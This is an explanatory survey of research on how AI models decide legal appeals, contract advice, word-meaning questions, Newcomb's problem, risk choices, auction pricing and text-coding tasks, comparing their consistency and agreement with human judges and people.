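A legal expert reviewed pairs of answers in which the same model had picked different winners for the same question, and found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The paired answers differed in how much weight they gave to the arguments or interests, much as the hospital models' answers did for the transfusion patient.

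All three models gave inconsistent answers across runs about a Colorado law that barred people from using certain criminal justice records to find customers. Lawyers and the director of a treatment programme wanted the records so that they could write to people facing traffic and alcohol charges, and argued that the law restricted their freedom of speech. Under the relevant test, a restriction on commercial speech may be no broader than the state's interest requires. The models sided with Colorado when they found that the law met this test and with the lawyers otherwise. GPT-4o gave its more common answer in 60% of runs, Claude in 55% and Gemini in 50%.

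A reader who saw only one of these answers would find a competent argument and no sign that another run might reach the opposite conclusion. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who settled a hard child custody dispute by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed him from the bench. The comparison is fair in that chance affects the outcome in both cases, although Shull knew he was leaving the decision to chance.

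### Closer to each other than to the courts

The models agreed with one another far more often than they agreed with the courts. GPT-4o and Claude picked the same winner 79% of the time, GPT-4o and Gemini 72%, and Gemini and Claude 70%. The models agreed with the courts between 46% and 54% of the time, and a coin toss would give 50%.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report that GPT-4o and Claude beat chance by a statistically significant margin, but they calculate their margin of error, about one percentage point, as if all 10,000 answers from a model were independent. The twenty answers to each question are mostly the same. Counting by question instead gives a margin of roughly four points, which makes GPT-4o's result borderline significant and the other two models' results indistinguishable from chance. Claude's answers were also far more stable than GPT-4o's, but they matched the courts' decisions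 no more often.

The researchers offer two explanations for why the models agree with each other. The summaries may slant each question towards one party, whereas the judges had the full record and both sides' briefs. Or the models may answer alike because their makers trained them on similar legal texts with similar methods. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since every model read the same summaries, written by o1. Testing the models on summaries written by another model would help, because a change in their answers would support the first explanation.

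The models' low agreement with the courts suggests that they were not simply reproducing memorized outcomes. That was a real possibility even with the names changed, because the Colorado question still names the state and several of the precedents. Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the models are bad at legal reasoning, since in every case one of the three judges would have decided the other way.

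All the figures in the table come from model versions that the providers have since replaced. The questions and code are public, so anyone can repeat the test on current models. Later legal experiments have tested newer models, but on different kinds of questions.

### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, tested what sways judges, which a split decision alone does not show. They gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal, with small changes to the file. They varied a weak precedent (an earlier ruling on the same legal issue) and legally irrelevant personal details about the defendant. Each judge saw one of the four resulting versions.

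The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, though law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant. The rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and found the reverse pattern. GPT-4o responded strongly to the precedent and not to sympathy for the defendant. Law students in the same experiment had behaved similarly. Legal scholars call this approach formalist, meaning that the decision follows from the legal materials alone. A "realist" judge also responds to factors such as fairness or sympathy.

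Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy. It sometimes mentioned the sympathetic facts but always treated them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a blog post that Claude drafted from their paper and they lightly edited, describes this tendency as embedded in the model's architecture. Failed prompts can't show that, because a company's training choices could produce the same tendency in a model with any architecture.

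GPT-4o strongly tended to follow precedent in the war crimes case but gave conflicting answers on 43% of the split appeals. These results are compatible, because a tendency to follow authority doesn't settle a case in which both sides have authority to cite. The war crimes briefs focused on a single, easily understood legal issue, whereas the split appeals presented the best arguments for each side.

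### Which state's law applies to a car accident

Posner and Saran's next study, *Silicon Formalism*, used GPT-5 and a more routine legal problem. It repeated an experiment from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. The two parties live in one state and the accident happened in another, and the judge must choose which state's law governs the claim. The states are Kansas and Nebraska, which swap roles in half of the files.

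The right answer depends on where the court sits. Wyoming has a rule that the law of the place where the accident happened applies. South Dakota has a standard under which the court looks for the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann take this to mean the state where both parties live. They also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic, which made eight versions in all.

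GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in both courts and all eight versions. The human judges did so in 52% of cases, which is close to chance. According to the French report *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, the judges matched GPT-5's perfect score in only two versions, both under Wyoming's rule. They followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 61 judges were split across the eight versions, with fewer than eight judges per version on average.

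In the traffic case, sympathy made no significant difference to GPT-5 or to the judges. The judges' response to the war criminal's personal details in the first experiment therefore does not show that sympathy generally sways judges.

Some models are less strict than GPT-5, so not all model judges are formalists. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* gives the results for the other models that Posner and Saran tested. Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law in 100% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92%, o4-mini in 79% and Llama 4 Maverick in 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 followed it in 50%, slightly below the human judges.

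A score near 50% can also come from a consistent policy. A decision-maker who always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota case. Some of the judges seem to have leaned that way. Spamann and Klerman, in their own summary published by Lutzi (2023) as *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought, by Holger Spamann & Daniel M. Klerman*, report that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to decide by the older rule. They also found some bias towards plaintiffs in both courts.

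Klerman and Spamann's paper appeared in 2022, so GPT-5 may have encountered the experiment and its intended answers in training, which could have contributed to its perfect score. A new dispute with the same design would make Posner and Saran's comparison more reliable.

### Whether strict judging is better judging

Posner and Saran do not treat formalism as a virtue. They argue that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result. They also reason, in a passage quoted by US bankruptcy judge Norton (2025), that GPT must be a worse judge than the professionals unless the law students are better judges than the professionals. In April 2026, Posner made the point to an audience by asking, "Would you want law students to be judges?", according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges'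 Compare to Human Ones?*.

The comparison with students is weaker than it seems, because experienced judges may be better than students overall and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's personal details. In the war crimes experiment, those details affected the judges' decisions, which gives a defendant with a less appealing life story good reason to prefer the formalist. The details never appeared in the judges' written reasons. If the judges were deliberately correcting an unjust result, they kept the correction out of the one document that the parties and a higher court could have examined.

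But GPT-4o's strong response to precedent was not clearly correct either. Spamann and Kloehn describe their precedent as weak, and a good judge may give a weak precedent little weight, so the response looks more like deference than legal skill.

The car accident case helps show how the value of consistency depends on the type of legal test. Under Wyoming's rule, the judge needs to know only where the accident happened, and a judge who applies the other state's law has made a mistake or defied the rule. GPT-5's consistency is a clear advantage under such a rule, because people plan around rules and settle disputes out of court when they can predict how a judge will apply them.

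South Dakota's standard requires the court to judge which state's connection to the dispute matters more. Klerman and Spamann's answer is a reasonable reading, but a judge who weighs the connections differently may be using the discretion the standard allows. Posner and Saran accept this and caution against reading the judges' departures as carelessness. GPT-5's 100% in South Dakota therefore shows only that it always agreed with Klerman and Spamann's reading, and leaves open whether it would notice a case in which that reading leads to an injustice.

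Discretion does not fully justify the judges' departures from the law, however. Those who went back to the old rule in South Dakota were replacing a flexible test with a rigid one, which is less suited to doing justice in individual cases. They also didn't favour the more sympathetic party. The same defence would apply to GPT-4.1, which followed the law about as often as the judges did, but few people would call its departures wise. To tell judgement from error, researchers would need cases in which applying the law strictly leads to a result that most people consider unjust, and matched cases in which it doesn't. A wise judge would depart from the law mainly in the first group.

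Posner suggests that models are formalists because they learn from the "official story" of law. Judicial opinions present decisions as following from legal reasons, and textbooks idealise the process further. The war crimes experiment fits this account, because the judges didn't mention the defendant's character in their written reasons, and a model trained on such opinions would never learn that it had mattered. But GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout presumably learned from similar material and followed the law only half the time, so training material can't be the whole explanation.

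He also objects to model judges on institutional grounds, however well they decide. Human judges work within a hierarchy of courts and answer to public and political pressure. He said of close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." The issue may arise first outside the courts, since the American Arbitration Association has already developed a platform for AI-driven arbitration.

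### Advice on breaking a contract

Most people who ask a model about the law want advice, and good advice often depends on values as well as legal rules. One old dispute is over whether a seller who has promised goods to one buyer may break the contract when another buyer offers more. Economists call this an "efficient breach" if the seller can compensate the first buyer in full and still be better off. Oliver Wendell Holmes and Richard Posner regarded a contract as a choice between performing and paying damages. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin objects that money alone can't remedy a deliberately broken promise.

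In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner describes an experiment, run with Matthew Krzus, that put this choice to five AI systems and collected 158,388 decisions. In the basic version, GPT-5 advised breach 100% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%. Every model correctly calculated that breach became profitable at about $2,001, so arithmetic errors do not explain the gap. Rizner suggests that the models may have different built-in norms about keeping promises.

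The huge number of decisions makes these percentages precise for the cases tested, and a gap of 96 percentage points is far too large to be noise. However, the results don't show how the models would advise on other kinds of contract. Rizner works for Filevine, a legal technology company that also issued the working paper.

Adding a liquidated-damages clause, which fixes in advance what a party must pay for breaking the contract, raised the rate at which models advised breach by an average of 8.9 points. The increase was 19.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 18.1 for Claude Opus 4.1. Tess Wilkinson-Ryan had found a similar effect in people, who seem to treat an agreed price for breach as permission. The clause changes the facts of the case, so it can be reasonable for the advice to change.

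The effect of telling the model to act as the client's attorney is harder to justify. That instruction raised Claude Opus 4.1's willingness to advise breach by 24.4 points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21.0, while GPT-5's stayed at 100%. A law firm that included it in a standard prompt for all its software would therefore push two of these models in opposite directions.

Rizner recommends that lawyers disclose which model and prompt they used and check important advice on several systems. Checking would reveal the disagreement between models, but a majority vote could not resolve it, because the result would depend on which models the firm included. He also suggests that parties who expect to rely on AI could name a "model of record" in the contract. That would prevent each side from choosing its favourite model after a dispute begins, though they would still have to agree on the version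 and the wording of the question.

### The ordinary meaning of a word

The wording of the question matters especially when judges ask models what words mean. Few American judges seem to use AI for decisions so far. In a March 2026 survey of federal judges, fewer than 5% of those who use AI said they use it to inform or make decisions, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. But Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has openly asked chatbots about the ordinary meaning of legal terms. In one case, an insurer and a contractor disagreed over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Newsom reasoned that a model trained on everything from novels to online comment threads could usefully predict how ordinary people use a word.

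Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested that argument on 138 insurance scenarios from an earlier study, which had collected answers from more than 1,300 American speakers of English. They put each scenario to 15 models in nine wordings. Some wordings only reversed "yes or no" or swapped the order of two options, while others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that the customer was covered, or with a statement that the customer was not. The researchers then translated every reply into "covered" or "not covered". All nine replies matched in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.

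That figure makes the models look worse than they are. One of the nine wordings asks whether the model disagrees that the customer is not covered, which the researchers concede is confusing even for people. The best model, GPT-4, gave the same judgment on at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. But confusing questions are only part of the problem. After the researchers set aside the four wordings that most often produced a minority answer, the remaining five still gave a unanimous result only 33% of the time. The human participants did not answer all nine versions, so the study can't show how much ordinary speakers' answers would have varied.

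When asked the plain yes-or-no question, three of the smaller models gave the same answer for all 138 scenarios, and three others gave the same answer for at least 127. These models were very consistent, but their answers carried almost no information about what the words meant.

GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, again when asked the plain question. Its probabilities explained 60% of the variation in how many people considered the customer covered. Even with the cut-off between yes and no tuned to the human data, it predicted the majority's view in only 83% of scenarios, while always answering "covered" would have been right in 61%. In one scenario, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint and the tub cracks, damaging the house. Her policy covers a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people thought she was covered.

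Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little or no training beyond the basic stages, because Newsom's argument rests on the amount of text that models are trained on. Most were small open models, and they were tested on the probability of the first word of the answer, so they could not reason before answering. Newer systems may do better, so the results are stronger evidence against Newsom's rationale than against current chatbots.

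Lawyers could also exploit a model's sensitivity to wording. With Llama's 70-billion-parameter model, changing "do you agree that he is covered" to "do you agree that he is not covered" shifted the share of "covered" judgments by more than 40 percentage points. A party could try several wordings and show the court only the one that helped its case, a practice the researchers call "prompt shopping". This would be harder if the parties had to disclose every query they ran, or if the court fixed the wording before anyone saw an answer.

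### One answer to an open question

Better models could reduce these errors, but some legal terms have more than one reasonable meaning. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use "ambiguity collapse" to mean a model settling on a single reading of such a term, bypassing the debate people would normally have about it.

Courts settle ambiguous terms too, and the paper accepts that models must often choose a meaning to be useful, but it objects to how they do so. One model's tendency can affect everyone who uses it, such as every anaesthetist in a hospital, and users may take its polished reply as final. By contrast, a court's ruling comes from a named judge who gives reasons, and the losing side can usually appeal. When a judge adopts a model's reading, some of the power to interpret the law passes to the company that built the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues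 extend this worry to proposals for a "silicon reasonable person", a model that stands in for the ordinary person whose judgement the law uses to decide whether someone acted reasonably. Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, examines whether models can predict such judgements, but even accurate predictions would not settle who should make the decision.

The argument is conceptual, but the experiments on appeals and contracts add detail to it. On the Colorado question, the answer varied between runs, so a user would have seen the ambiguity only by asking more than once. GPT-5's advice about breaking a contract never varied in the basic version, so a user would have had to ask a second model to learn that the matter was open. In each of the 500 appeals, by contrast, the losing side had a published dissent that argued for the other answer.

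## Newcomb's problem and choices under risk

Newcomb's problem has fixed payoffs and easy arithmetic, yet philosophers have disagreed about the answer since Robert Nozick published it in 1969. They disagree because they hold different theories of rational choice, so a model's answer can show which theory its choices resemble.

### Two boxes and a predictor

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The chooser can take either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A highly accurate predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing.

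*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) notes that two ordinary principles conflict in Newcomb's problem. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever that box contains. But if someone takes both, the predictor has probably foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) attributes this argument for one-boxing to Nozick.

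Causal decision theory counts only the effects of a choice. The choice can't change what is already in the boxes, so the theory recommends taking both. Evidential decision theory also treats the choice as evidence about the world. One-boxing is good evidence that the million is there, so this theory usually recommends it.

The evidence does not have to be strong. If the predictor is right with probability $p$, whichever choice the person makes, the two options have equal evidential expected value when

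$$p \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}000 + (1-p) \times 1{,}000{,}000$$

This gives $p = 0.5005$, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough to favour one-boxing. For a small prize $s$ and a large prize $L$, the threshold is $1/2 + s/(2L)$, which rises as the prizes get closer in size.

In the smoking lesion problem, a genetic lesion causes both a tendency to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Under causal decision theory, a person who enjoys smoking should smoke. Under a simple version of evidential decision theory, they should abstain, because smoking is evidence of having the lesion. Many defenders of evidential decision theory reply that people who already feel the urge to smoke learn nothing more from acting on it. Under functional decision theory, an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure operates,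 including in a predictor's model of the agent. Such an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem.

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. "Halfers" say that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, and "thirders" say 1/3.

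### Understanding a theory and preferring it

In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a set of questions that test a model's skill in decision theory separately from which theory it prefers. The skill questions have correct answers, such as what a particular theory recommends in a given case, so a model can get full marks on them whichever theory it prefers. The attitude questions ask what the model itself would recommend. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the current version, DTBench, has 407 skill questions and 130 attitude questions, and random guessing scores 40% on the skill questions.

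Oesterheld and colleagues found that models more skilled in decision theory were more likely to one-box, as were models that did better on general tests of ability. Anthropic similarly found in its 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory (quoted in Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*).

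This correlation doesn't show that one-boxing is correct. More capable models are usually newer, and their developers have trained them on different material with different methods. Professional philosophers presumably understand the theories too, but more of them favour two-boxing than one-boxing. The attitude score is also a rough measure. Functional and evidential decision theory agree on most of the questions, so the score can't show which of the two a model favours. One question asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her program will make an agent behave more in line with causal decision theory. "No" counts as the causal answer, but a model could also give that answer on the grounds that the warning is unnecessary.

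The best models now make few mistakes on the skill questions. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% correctly. Such a model is therefore unlikely to prefer one theory over another because it misunderstands them.

### Seven models take one box

An informal test in early 2026 covered four American models (ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4) and three Chinese ones (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max). The tester asked each model for its "personal answers" to Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty, along with its confidence in each. All seven chose one box in Newcomb's problem and took the "thirder" position on Sleeping Beauty, which puts the probability of heads at one third.

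The reported answers came from single conversations, with only a few informal repeats, so they are weak evidence of how consistently the models answer. Two of the models were run from the tester's own account, where saved preferences might have affected them, although later anonymous queries gave about the same results. In a later check of newer models with more runs, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each picked functional decision theory as its preferred theory in 100 out of 100 answers.

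Philosophers are much more divided. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 39% chose both boxes, the most common answer. Nozick reported that the people he asked split almost evenly, and that each side thought the other was being silly. If the seven models had each picked one of the two options at random, the chance of all seven agreeing would have been 1 in 64. Their agreement therefore probably has a common cause, though not necessarily a good argument.

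The tester then asked whether the models would change their answer if the $1 million became $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. Qwen declined to give a personal answer when asked again. The other four stayed with one box, though Gemini became much less confident.

The formula above suggests that a principled decision-maker can change its answer when the prizes change. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,001, the accuracy threshold rises to 0.9995. If the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxing has an evidential expected value of about $991 and two-boxing about $1,010. DeepSeek did this calculation and switched to two boxes, as evidential decision theory requires. Grok got roughly the same figures and still took one box, although causal, evidential and functional decision theory would all favour two boxes at that accuracy. Claude argued that one-boxing still wins by a dollar, which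 is true if the predictor never errs. The tester's question did not specify the accuracy, so the different answers may partly reflect different assumptions about it.

On the smoking lesion, all six models that answered chose to smoke, Kimi with low confidence. One-boxing and smoking together fit functional decision theory, which some of the models mentioned, though they may not have used it to reach their answers. The same choices also fit the more sophisticated version of evidential decision theory, and a model could have learned a popular answer to each puzzle separately.

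### Memory, training or reasoning

The common cause may be memorised discussion of the puzzles. The tester's opening prompt named the two puzzles without describing them, so the models had to recall the details from training, and probably recalled familiar arguments too. A better test would describe the same choice in a new story, without the name, and vary the predictor's accuracy and the prizes. A model applying evidential decision theory should switch between one-boxing and two-boxing near the calculated threshold, while a model repeating a remembered verdict would probably one-box on both sides of it.

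Kundu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the prisoner's dilemma, the game behind Robinson and Burden's stories. They told nine models how similar their partner was to them, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and tested each condition ten times. If a similar partner is likely to make the same choice, cooperating is evidence that the partner will cooperate too. Under causal decision theory, that evidence is irrelevant and a player should defect.

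The models disagreed. Six, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of runs, but its cooperation rate then fell back to zero. GPT-4o's choices varied between runs at every level. Agreement on a famous puzzle may therefore not carry over to a related choice. However, this test used different models from the Newcomb test, several of them smaller, so the earlier seven might have agreed here too.

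Even models using the same decision theory can switch from defection to cooperation at different levels of similarity, because they can make different assumptions about a partner who doesn't copy their choice. Suppose a model gets 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Cooperation has the higher expected value above 33% similarity if a partner who doesn't copy the model always defects, but only above 71% if that partner always does the opposite of what the model does. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' written reasoning, though the first was much more common.

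Some of the cooperation had little to do with calculation. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 also cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated less when the score described differences between the players instead of similarities. But with more reasoning effort, the models' behaviour matched the researchers' mathematical account of similarity more closely, which is some evidence that reasoning contributes.

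Shared training could also produce agreement, for instance if human raters at several companies preferred answers that sounded cooperative. Comparing the same model before and after each stage of training would help test this. One experiment has shown that training can change a model's preferred theory. Researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, rewarding answers that earned more than others in the same group. This favours defection, because a defector gains from any copy that cooperates. After the training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory is correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from evidential to causal and two changed the other way.

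That training gave Kimi no new philosophical argument, so a change in its stated theory does not necessarily reflect better reasoning. The experiment does not show what produced the unanimity in early 2026, and the three explanations can all be partly true. For example, a model might learn an argument from its training text, receive rewards for repeating it and still apply it correctly to a new case.

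### Separating belief from caution

Newcomb's problem specifies that the predictor is highly accurate, but most people facing a risky decision have to judge the danger themselves. A model that makes a bold choice may have underestimated the danger, or recognised and accepted it.

In July 2026, Sun, Min and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*. Six models and 100 people did three tasks. They steered a drone across a grid in a hidden wind, assigned an urgency level to a simulated patient whose vital signs kept changing, and divided money among three assets of low, medium and high volatility. In each task they rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers placed their decisions on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive.

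Suppose two models both rate a patient's danger at 70, but one assigns the second most urgent level and the other assigns the third. Their ratings are the same, so the models differ in how they act on them. If the second model had rated the danger at 40, its choice might instead reflect that lower rating.

The researchers fitted a curve to each model's results on each task, giving the expected decision $E(x)$ at each danger rating $x$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They measured risk attitude as the area under that curve:

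$$A = \int_0^1 E(x)\,dx$$

The result is the model's average decision, on a scale from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive), across all possible danger ratings. The slope of the curve measures sensitivity, or how strongly decisions respond to perceived danger.

Each model completed 100 varied trials per task for this ranking, in which 1 is the most cautious. The last column comes from separate trials repeated under fixed conditions. It shows the share of decisions in the most common category when the model's danger ratings were similar, averaged over the three tasks.

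| Model | Drone | Triage | Investment | Same decision at similar danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 99.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 4 | 4 | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 4 | 5 | 5 | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 87.7% |
| Grok 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 80.3% |

Five models ranked in the same order, from most cautious to most aggressive, in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the most aggressive in the drone task but the most cautious in triage and investment. Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement between the three rankings (Kendall's W of 1, on a scale from 0 to 1), but they excluded Grok from that calculation. With Grok included, W is about 0.62.

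Chance is a poor explanation for the pattern that remains, although excluding a model after seeing the results is normally a reason for suspicion. If all the rankings were random, the probability of finding one model among the six whose removal leaves the other five in the same order across three tasks would be at most 1 in 2,400. Sensitivity was much less consistent, so a model that reacts strongly to danger in one task may not do so in another.

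The drone task is the weakest part of the evidence. Agents rated its danger after the flight, when they knew about any collisions, so the rating may partly reflect how the flight went. The researchers also counted up and down moves as corrections for the wind, although the wind pushed the drone horizontally, along the axis between the start and the goal. Those moves might avoid a wall, but they can't undo that push. Grok's reversal may therefore come from how the researchers measured caution. In the triage and investment tasks, agents gave the rating alongside the decision, and all six models had the same order in both.

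The models also covered a narrower range of attitudes to risk than the people. Sun and colleagues attribute this to training that pulls models towards an average attitude, but six models would usually span a narrower range than 100 people even if both came from the same population. The study did not treat the human answers as correct, so it can't show which model had the best attitude.

### Less variation than people

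In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) found low variation in a larger set of simulated decision-makers. They gave 40 demographic profiles to each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had every simulated person sell items in 60 auctions. The seller set a reserve price, the lowest acceptable payment, before seeing the bids. The highest bidder then paid the second-highest bid or the reserve price, whichever was greater.

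People's reserve prices had a standard deviation of 23.3, compared with 7.6 to 11.7 for the models. The models earned slightly more per round, partly because their lower reserve prices led to more sales. Repeating the whole experiment gave results that correlated above 0.99 with the originals, and changing the temperature made little difference.

However, the models' steady prices were on average too low to maximise profit. The best reserve price $r$ maximises $r(1-F(r))$, where $F(r)$ is the chance that a bidder values the item at less than $r$. That price is about 42 for one kind of bidder in the experiment and about 63 for the other, regardless of how many bidders there are. The models' averages ranged from 16 to 23. The human average of 27 was also too low, but the models underpriced more consistently.

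A model that varies little on an unchanged task may still react to small changes in it. Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, a summary of research by the same three people, reports that models often react more sharply than people to minor changes in a scenario, but gives no figures. The effect is plausible given how much other models' value choices depended on the story around them, but a company simulating its customers would need to measure it on its own scenarios.

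### Patience and equal pay

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) tested models on economic choices that have a best answer and on choices that depend on what the chooser values. In three benchmarks of the first kind, models bought supplies, matched workers to tasks and set prices, learning from feedback over up to 100 rounds. The researchers scored the models against the best possible result, which they could calculate. On the hardest matching problems, GPT-5 scored 90.5 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 3.2.

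For choices that depend on values, researchers designed "litmus tests", which measure a preference without scoring it as right or wrong. In one test, 16 models chose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger sum later. Their choices implied annual interest rates from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where a higher rate means less patience. The test measures attitudes to waiting rather than to risk.

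Adding one of 36 names for the user barely changed the implied rates. Differences between the six models in this check explained 97.9% of the variation. But adding a name is a much smaller change than rewriting the situation, so the rates may not be as stable when the situation is rewritten.

Another litmus test had models assign tasks to four workers, balancing the company's revenue against equal pay. Equalising pay cost roughly 30% of the highest possible revenue. On a scale from 0 (full priority for equality) to 1 (full priority for revenue), Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.69, while the other 15 models scored below 0.35.

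Fish and colleagues also measured whether each model could pursue either goal when told to, and how much its score varied between runs. Claude Opus 4.1 was highly competent at both goals. It favored equality on average, with a score of 0.19, but each run scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8, so it sometimes put revenue well ahead of equal pay. Claude Opus 4.5, a later release, averaged 0.01, and its score hardly varied.

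## Fact-checking and text coding: equal accuracy, different answers

Fact-checking and text coding (sorting or scoring texts by fixed rules) are supposed to have right answers, unlike questions about patience or equal pay, where models can differ without either being wrong. Two models with the same accuracy are still not necessarily interchangeable, because they may get different questions wrong. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. They never disagree if they get the same 20 questions wrong, disagree on 40 if their mistakes never coincide, and disagree on 32 on average if their mistakes are independent (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32).

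### Similar scores on benchmarks

Yang and Wang (February 2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, measured how often real models with similar scores disagree, using existing answers to two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions from 14 disciplines) and GPQA (448 expert-level science questions). Models with similar accuracy gave different answers to 16% to 66% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17% to 65% of the GPQA questions. Among models with more than 60% accuracy, the ranges were 16% to 38% on MMLU-Pro and 17% to 32% on GPQA.

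These models also seem to make many of the same mistakes. Two models that are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently would disagree on at least 42% of questions. No pair in the top group disagreed that often.

### How coding errors change a study's result

For the many researchers who use models to turn texts into data, it matters which texts a model gets wrong. Yang and Wang illustrate this with a simulation of 10,000 patients, about half of whom take a new antibiotic. A coder reads each patient's notes and records whether they mention a side effect. The drug's true effect is a logistic regression coefficient of 1.0.

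A coder who flips 15% of the labels at random produces an estimate of 0.62. A second coder is right 93.6% of the time but misses 25% of the side effects among patients on the drug and only 1% in the comparison group. This makes the drug look safer and gives an estimate of 0.37. A third coder is right 93.8% of the time, but most of the side effects this coder misses are in the comparison group, and the estimate rises to 1.43. The second and third coders are more accurate than the first, but their estimates are further from the true value.

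To see whether this happens in practice, Yang and Wang used eight open models, which anyone can download, to recode the texts from two published studies. They ran the models at temperature 0.

The first study was James Kim and colleagues' 2021 trial of a literacy programme, with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in 30 American schools. Human graders had scored the pupils' essays, and their scores on social studies topics gave an effect of 0.44 in favour of the programme. The models' scores all gave positive effects too, but these ranged from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B, which is 84% larger. On science topics, the models' estimates ranged from 0.11 to 0.22. The scores from gpt-oss-120B correlated most closely with the human graders' scores (0.73), but those from Gemma-3-27B, with a correlation of 0.65, gave the estimate nearest to 0.44.

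The second study, by Rozenas and Stukal (2019), was about economic news on Russian state television. Crowd workers had labelled whether each news fragment attributed events to Russian officials. In their labels, officials were about 24 percentage points more likely to feature in good news than in bad. Officials also appeared more often in good news when gpt-oss-20B or gpt-oss-120B did the labelling, but more often in bad news when Gemma-3-27B or Qwen-2.5-72B did it. Any two coders, counting the crowd workers as one, disagreed on 29% to 66% of the fragments.

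Gemma came closest to the human result on the essays but got the opposite of the human result on the news, so a model's performance on one coding task does not reliably predict its performance on another. But the reanalyses compare models of very different sizes, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, and do not show that the models were equally accurate at these tasks. The human labels may also contain errors, especially for the news, where deciding whether a report credits an official takes some interpretation.

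### Five models check 997 claims

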